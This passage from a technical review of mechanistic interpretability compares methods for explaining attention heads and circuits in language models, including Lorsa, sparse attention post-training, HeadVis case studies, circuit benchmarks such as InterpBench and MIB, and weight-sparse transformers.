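1. An encoder computes the activation of each feature at every source position, as in an SAE.
2. Each feature has a learned set of weights for the heads in the layer. It combines their attention patterns using these weights, and the combined pattern moves its activation to later positions.
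3. A decoder writes the feature's direction to the residual stream there.

Jermyn and colleagues trained versions with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. For comparison, they trained others in which each feature could use only one head. These restricted versions usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Their features also looked worse and more often attended between seemingly unrelated tokens.

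Jermyn and colleagues considered this moderate evidence for attention superposition. A feature that can mix heads is more flexible, so it might fit better even if the model had no functions spread over several heads. The worse features are harder to explain this way.

They also found signs that functions are spread over layers. To reach the same error, an SAE trained jointly on the value vectors of two layers needed about half as many active features as separate SAEs for each layer. But much of the residual stream persists from one layer to the next, so some of this reduction may come from information that both layers read rather than from a shared function.

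*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, trained so that only a few are necessary on any input. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the parts of the attention layers also typically span several heads. For instance, one part of the query weights and one part of the key weights together detect "it" with a verb such as "is".

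Luger and colleagues write that they have no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. They would want to see a behaviour that is hard to understand in any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. Measurements so far show that units spread over several heads describe attention layers more compactly, which makes superposition likely but doesn't establish it.

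### Dictionaries for attention layers

Some dictionaries try to replace heads with better units. Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers and found features for induction and for short-range and long-range context. These SAEs are easy to train because they process one position at a time. Jermyn and colleagues added such features to CLT graphs but found them less useful than expected, because the features often resembled others already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. Multi-token transcoders show where each feature's information comes from and where it goes, but they use the original model's attention patterns without explaining them.

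*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), a method from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that trains replacement heads with QK circuits of their own. Lorsa replaces the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 and keeps only the 64 most active at each position. In Llama-3.1-8B, it replaces the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000 and keeps 128. Each new head reads one direction and writes one direction, so its output at a position is a single number times a fixed vector.

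Many Lorsa heads are narrower versions of known heads. One performs induction only for the word "you", a function split about equally between two of Pythia's original heads. He and colleagues found that about a quarter of Lorsa heads were spread over several original ones. In automated tests of interpretability, Lorsa heads scored about as well as features from SAEs on attention outputs, with six wins, three losses and 15 ties.

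Addition shows how the narrow heads combine. For "36+62=", six Lorsa heads in Llama bring the two numbers to the last position, three for each number. Of the three that respond to 36, one covers numbers from 27 to 43, another covers last digits from 4 to 6, and the third covers last digits from 6 to 8. The two last-digit ranges overlap only at 6, and 36 is the only number from 27 to 43 that ends in 6.

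| Dictionary | Attention patterns | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE on attention outputs | The original model's, and the heads behind a feature vary by prompt | Doesn't explain where heads attend |
| Multi-token transcoder | A fixed mixture of the original heads' patterns for each feature | Doesn't explain where heads attend |
| Lorsa | Its own, from newly learned queries and keys | Many heads share one QK circuit |

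Lorsa's weakness matters because the QK circuit was what needed explaining. Giving each Lorsa head its own small QK circuit made reconstruction much worse, so groups of 64 heads in Pythia and 128 in Llama share a full-sized one. Each group is similar to an original attention head with separate outputs, though the heads in some groups have no obvious common theme. In early attempts, He et al. also failed to find Lorsa heads that compose through queries or keys, as the two heads in the induction mechanism do.

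In all three methods, each unit writes along one direction. Luger and colleagues point out that this splits a function such as copying, which can move almost any token, into many features. Lorsa, for example, has separate induction heads for "ve", surnames and abbreviations, though these may be better described as one mechanism.

Jermyn and colleagues also tried to break up the QK circuit directly. They trained pairs of query features and key features whose combined scores, after softmax, had to reproduce a head's actual attention pattern. Including the softmax accounts for the competition between positions, which QK attribution leaves out. When each query or key feature was a single direction, they struggled to match the patterns using a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features they trained.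 Some of these were quite abstract, such as one that matched syllables starting with C or K.

The website Neuronpedia can now generate attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include Lorsa heads alongside transcoder features (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). For each Lorsa head, the graphs list the pairs of features that contribute most to its attention. These pairs explain the attention of the Lorsa heads that replace the model's original heads, so researchers would need a separate test to tell whether the original heads attend for the same reasons.

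### Training models to attend to less

Another option is to change the model so that fewer heads are involved in each step. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) give every head a gate for each pair of positions, then continue training to minimise the number of open gates while keeping the loss close to a set target. A closed gate blocks attention between two positions completely, whereas softmax alone gives every position at least a little attention.

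In GPT-2, only 0.22 per cent of the connections between positions stayed open, far fewer than one per token for a typical head. In OLMo, which has 7 billion parameters, 0.44 per cent stayed open. The target loss was slightly above the original, at 3.50 compared with 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 compared with 2.25 for OLMo. OLMo largely kept its performance on benchmarks.

Draye and colleagues trained CLTs on the original and the sparse GPT-2 and compared their graphs. In their most striking example, the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80 per cent of the attribution from the features for "large" to the output "small", compared with more than 40 in the original. Over ten graphs, with the threshold at 90 per cent, the sparse model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of key and query positions. Calculating the attributions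 for one graph took several minutes instead of several hours.

Draye and colleagues then traced what determined where the five heads attended. The keys depended on features for "opposite" and "large", and the queries mainly on features for bracketed tokens. This only partly matches the account by Kamath and colleagues, although Draye and colleagues say the two agree. In Haiku, the "opposite" features that mattered were on the query side, while in the sparse GPT-2 they were on the key side.

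The models and prompts differ, so both accounts may be right. But the sparse model was made by training the original GPT-2 further, which can move a function from many heads to a few. We therefore can't infer from the sparse model's five heads how the function was distributed across the original's 40. The method is most useful to someone willing to deploy the sparse model itself.

### Looking at heads across many texts

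In the Aunt Sally and banana case studies, heads are named for what they do on one prompt, and Kamath and colleagues warn that the same heads may do other things on other prompts. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues released HeadVis, a tool for examining what a head does across a large sample of text. It shows attention patterns and attributions for the QK and OV circuits. By June, Lin and Chanin had released a public version with more than 36,000 heads from 37 models (*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, 2026).

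Luger and colleagues used this method on four heads in Haiku. One is an induction head that works on sounds. In a poem, it attended from the end of "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". The query side had a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key side had one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would, so the head differed from literal induction only in its QK circuit.

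One early-layer head is polysemantic. Earlier work had found that it helps the model track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also connects the parts of long words that the tokenizer has split, and the two tokens of a year such as 1776 ("1" and "776"). The queries, keys and outputs for these three functions form separate clusters. From the attributions, the head appeared to respond to all years from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year in turn, it attended strongly only up to 1986. A list of matching features for one example therefore does not reliably predict the head's behaviour on another.

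The head that helps choose multiple-choice answers also retrieves relevant content in sentiment classification and in dialogue. Quite different features are active in each case, but the key weights map the features that mark relevant content to similar vectors. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one broad function, though they can't describe it precisely enough to test. If they are right, dividing the head into simple units would hide what those units have in common.

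The last head attends to the item that doesn't belong. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, though one was foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the country's name attended most to the foreign city. This happens because the head's weights make a country's query dissimilar to the keys of its own cities. Their vectors are somewhat similar in the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17, but after the query and key projections the average is −0.47. For cities in other countries, the average after projection is close to zero.

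On ordinary text, this head's behaviour was much harder to recognise. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. QK attribution showed that a feature for Zambia was active at "a" and had raised the attention score. An earlier head had put the feature there after attending from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. Replacing it with each of the 51 other African countries gave a median of 0.27.

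This is composition through keys, which is also how a previous-token head prepares "Dursley" for an induction head. Researchers could find it in the two-layer model by multiplying matrices, but in Haiku they needed features, because the word "a" itself has nothing to do with Zambia.

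## The same behaviour examined by several methods, and tests with known answers

Researchers have studied a few behaviours with more than one method, which lets them compare the explanations. Agreement between methods is reassuring but doesn't prove an explanation right, so they have also built models whose circuits they know in advance.

### The indirect-object circuit again

The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small relies mainly on a position signal, which the name mover heads use to locate the first occurrence of the name to avoid. Patching whole heads revealed this signal but not how it encodes position. It could encode the number of tokens from the start of the sentence, or the name's place relative to some other word.

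Kissane and colleagues investigated this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the outputs of attention layers. They ablated features at the second "John" in layers 5 and 6, which contain induction heads, and examined the ones that mattered. These features suggested that the signal records whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". To test this, they replaced both layers' outputs at that position with outputs from prompts that were almost entirely different but preserved this relation. The model kept 93 per cent of its logit difference, on a scale where zeroing the outputs counts as 0.

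This refines the head-level account without contradicting it. The evidence for the refinement still comes from patching, but the features suggested what to test.

*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used SAEs to predict which heads belong to the circuit. Replacing every head's activations with corrupted ones gave a logit difference of −3.55. Leaving the predicted heads intact raised it to 3.62, and leaving Wang and colleagues' heads intact raised it to 4.11, both higher than the full model's score. In Wang and colleagues' own test, which replaced the other heads' activations with averages, their circuit scored lower than the full model. Whether the circuit scores above or below the full model therefore depends on the details of the test.

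Transcoders are less suited to this task because the known circuit consists of attention heads. A standard attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it could show "Mary" being copied but not why the model copied that name rather than "John".

### "Greater than" in neurons and in features

MLPs are central to another well-studied behaviour of GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used patching to trace this behaviour to MLP neurons that together raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of earlier years.

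Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from a company that specialises in interpretability, repeats the analysis with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of about 590,000 features. Its researchers built an attribution graph for the prompt about 1711 and selected the most influential features. They then varied the starting year and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered every possible answer. These are some of the features they found:

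| Feature | Starting years for which it has an effect | Answers it promotes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large numbers | Nearly all | Above 12, and most strongly above 60 |
| Narrow comparison | 6 to 14 | From 10 to about 30 |
| Single year | 11 only | Around 11 |
| Small numbers | Below 27 | Small numbers, which works against the task |
| Parity | Odd years | Even numbers |

The neurons compare the answer with the starting year, but the first of these features hardly depends on the starting year and would promote 62 even after 1790. Others look more like entries in a lookup table. Stranger still, the parity feature responds in ordinary text just before the second half of a contrast, such as "pros and cons".

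Both accounts could be accurate, since a sum of narrow and general features can produce the right answer even if no single feature performs the comparison. But the CLT's sparsity penalty may have split one general mechanism into many special cases. Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts. Goodfire selected its features on a single prompt, and suggests that using more might remove irrelevant features. Goodfire also did not intervene on the features in GPT-2, so we can't tell whether the model uses parity when comparing years.

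Some features also seemed to behave differently depending on the method used to examine them. The single-year feature affected the answer only for 1711, but the texts that activated it most contained many other numbers. Goodfire suggests that calculating each feature's effect separately misses interactions between features.

### Counting characters on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2025) combines three kinds of description to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. Because the model receives tokens rather than characters, deciding whether the next word fits requires it to add up the lengths of the tokens on the current line, compare the total with the line width, and compare the remaining space with the word's length.

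Each dictionary feature is active for a range of character counts, and each range overlaps the next, slightly higher one. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. In the residual stream, the counts lie along a smooth curve in a small number of dimensions, and the features divide this curve into segments.

Attention heads compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve relative to the other. A simplified version puts both on a circle. Let each character add an angle θ, so that a count c becomes (cos θc, sin θc) and a width w becomes (cos θw, sin θw). If a head's QK circuit rotates one of these vectors by θk before taking the dot product, the attention score is

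cos θ(w − c − k)

The score is highest when k characters remain (c = w − k). With θ = 3°, k = 5 and a width of 40, it is 1 at a count of 35 and cos 45° ≈ 0.71 at a count of 20. Several heads with different values of k can together estimate the remaining space more precisely than one head. The real curves are more complicated than a circle.

Using features alone, we would describe this comparison as a large table of interactions, with one weight for each pair of a count feature and a width feature. Every entry could be correct and we would still miss the single rotation that produces them all. But the features helped to find the curve, and examining the attention heads showed what the model does with it. Interventions supported this account, and the researchers also found character sequences that disrupt the count, a kind of visual illusion for the model.

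### Models with planted circuits

For GPT-2 and Haiku, nobody knows the complete mechanism, so there is no answer to check an explanation against. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built 86 small transformers with known circuits. Most started from Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into transformer weights. Tracr's own models are a poor test because most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition. The researchers therefore trained new models to follow the same programs, using three requirements:

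1. The model must give the correct output.
2. If a head or MLP is assigned to a step of the program, replacing its value with one from another input must have the same effect as the corresponding replacement in the program.
3. Replacing the value of any unassigned part must leave the output unchanged.

The third requirement was new. Without it, a model can meet the first two while unassigned parts still contribute to the computation. The trained models met all three requirements on the validation data, but setting unassigned parts to zero changed some outputs. This may mean that the planted circuits are not the whole mechanism, or only that zero ablation is unreliable.

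Gupta and colleagues compared circuit-finding methods on 16 of these models. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, clearly outperformed a method that learns which components to keep, although an earlier comparison on a few tasks had found little difference between the two. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Plain edge attribution patching did poorly, but this may be partly an artefact of the models' unusual training, which left them with very small gradients.

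The researchers didn't test SAEs on these models. Each model performs only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition. They regard the benchmark as a minimum standard, since a method that fails here is unlikely to find faithful circuits in a large model.

### Ranking the methods

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) by Mueller and colleagues tests circuit-finding methods on ordinary models and on one model with a planted indirect-object circuit. For the ordinary models, the table below gives the circuits' average departure from the full model, so 0 is the best score. For the planted circuit, the score is the probability that a method ranks a real connection above a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results for the indirect-object task:

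| Method | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | Planted circuit (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

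Across all tasks, EAP-IG generally did best. Surprisingly, exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 but did much worse than its approximations on Qwen and on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues could only run it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also measures one edge at a time, and more accurate estimates of individual effects don't necessarily produce a better circuit, since they may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

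A second part of the benchmark tests methods for locating variables instead of circuits. Suppose researchers hypothesize that a model adds numbers by carrying the one. The sum 17 + 25 involves a carry, but 30 + 47 does not. If the researchers have correctly located the carry, copying that part of the model's state from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

Distributed alignment search, which trains directions to pass this type of test, performed best. SAE features did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the model's states, which the benchmark calls neurons. The researchers selected SAE features and neurons with the same supervised procedure, so the usual defence of SAEs, that supervised methods have an unfair advantage on known concepts, doesn't explain this result. Because of the subspace illusion, the high score of distributed alignment search doesn't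 prove that it found the model's own variable.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects improved the circuits. Nonlinear methods substantially improved results in locating variables, but these gains call for some caution because a sufficiently flexible method can perform part of the computation itself.

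### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Better search helps only if the score can recognise a better circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the scores without relying on any search method. They took known or published circuits and exchanged some of their components for others, keeping the size the same. For each pair of circuits, they then compared two measurements:

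1. Faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's on one set of prompts.
2. Behaviour on fresh prompts, which for most tasks means how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. Signals outside the circuit always come from other prompts in this test.

If faithfulness favours the circuit with the worse behaviour, the researchers call this misranking. The table gives the percentage of pairs of edited circuits that were misranked, depending on what replaced the signals outside the circuit when they measured faithfulness:

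| Task | Other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Completing a Python docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronym | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

When signals were replaced with zeros on the greater-than task, the score was wrong more often than right. The comparison puts averages and zeros at some disadvantage, because the behavioural test always uses signals from other prompts as replacements. But misranking occurred even when both measurements used the same kind of replacement.

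Faithfulness also misranked circuits from four automated search methods. With replacements from other prompts, it scored the worse of two circuits higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs on these tasks. The consequences were usually small, with an average loss of 1 to 2 percentage points. EAP-IG had the highest rate of misranking, perhaps because its circuits were often nearly equal in quality. On the indirect-object task, they averaged 98 per cent agreement with the model.

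Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit depend on signals from outside it, so replacing those signals changes how the components behave. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the outside signals to their normal values. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that made faithfulness rank the better circuit higher, and it also worked on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of outside signals was enough.

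This is good evidence that context can determine which circuit ranks higher. But the researchers tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and a similar search might also reverse some correct rankings. They say restoration is a diagnostic and not a new score, because the restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute itself.

Behaviour is also an imperfect standard for comparing circuits. The published docstring circuit agreed with the model only 34 per cent of the time, and three of the four search methods found circuits that did slightly better on average, but better agreement doesn't show that a circuit is closer to the real mechanism.

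### Transformers with few connections

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described weight-sparse transformers, which make circuits easier to check by limiting how many connections a model can have. Training starts with a normal dense model. After each update, the researchers keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they keep over the first half of training. They also set about three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the model.

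To find the circuit for a task, they learn which individual neurons and channels they can remove while keeping the loss on that task below a target. They remove a part by fixing its activation at its average over the training data.

One circuit decides whether to close a Python string with a single or double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. In an early MLP, one neuron is active on either type of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
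2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so the final token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the final token, which determines the answer.

This is the separation between QK and OV circuits from 2021, reduced to one channel each. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could find the circuit without already knowing the task, but they doubt this for the bracket-counting circuit described earlier, whose six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

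They chose mean ablation instead of patching because patching can miss parts of a circuit that do the same thing on both prompts. In one task, the model must track whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies this name, even though the model needs it. In early experiments, patching gave good scores more easily but produced unsatisfying circuits.

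Geng and colleagues' results show a drawback of replacing components with their averages, which can put the remaining components in an unusual context. Gao and colleagues reply that unusual states should harm performance more often than help it, and so are unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is.

They still say that the circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. Swapping activations that supposedly mean the same thing worked only for some tasks. In early experiments, the circuits also did much worse when irrelevant parts took values from other inputs instead of their average values.

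The models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers have had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. On more complex tasks, many nodes still have several functions.

Gao and colleagues have begun to connect sparse models to existing dense ones by training a sparse model alongside maps that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. In one experiment, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The experiment shows that the translated change can control the dense model's answer, but it doesn't show that the dense model uses the same circuit.

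### The kinds of evidence compared

In this table, attribution patching shares a row with activation patching.

| Evidence | Unit studied | Scope | Causal? | Main blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight reading | QK and OV circuits of heads | All inputs, in small attention-only models | Follows directly from the weights | MLPs and superposition |
| Activation and path patching | Heads, layers and connections | The prompts tested for one task | Yes, though attribution patching only estimates the effects | Parts with the same state on both prompts, and backups |
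| Sparse autoencoders | Features at one layer | Text like the training data | Only with interventions | Missing or absorbed features, and connections between features |
| Attribution graphs | Transcoder features and their connections | One prompt | In the replacement model; the original needs interventions | Where heads attend, and steps the transcoder skips |
| QK attribution | Pairs of features in one head | Two positions in one prompt | Only with interventions | Competition from other positions |
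| Geometry of a representation | A curve or subspace | One variable across many prompts | Only with interventions | Variables that nobody thought to examine |
| Weight-sparse models | Individual neurons, channels and weights | One task in the sparse model | Yes, through ablation | How ordinary dense models perform the task |
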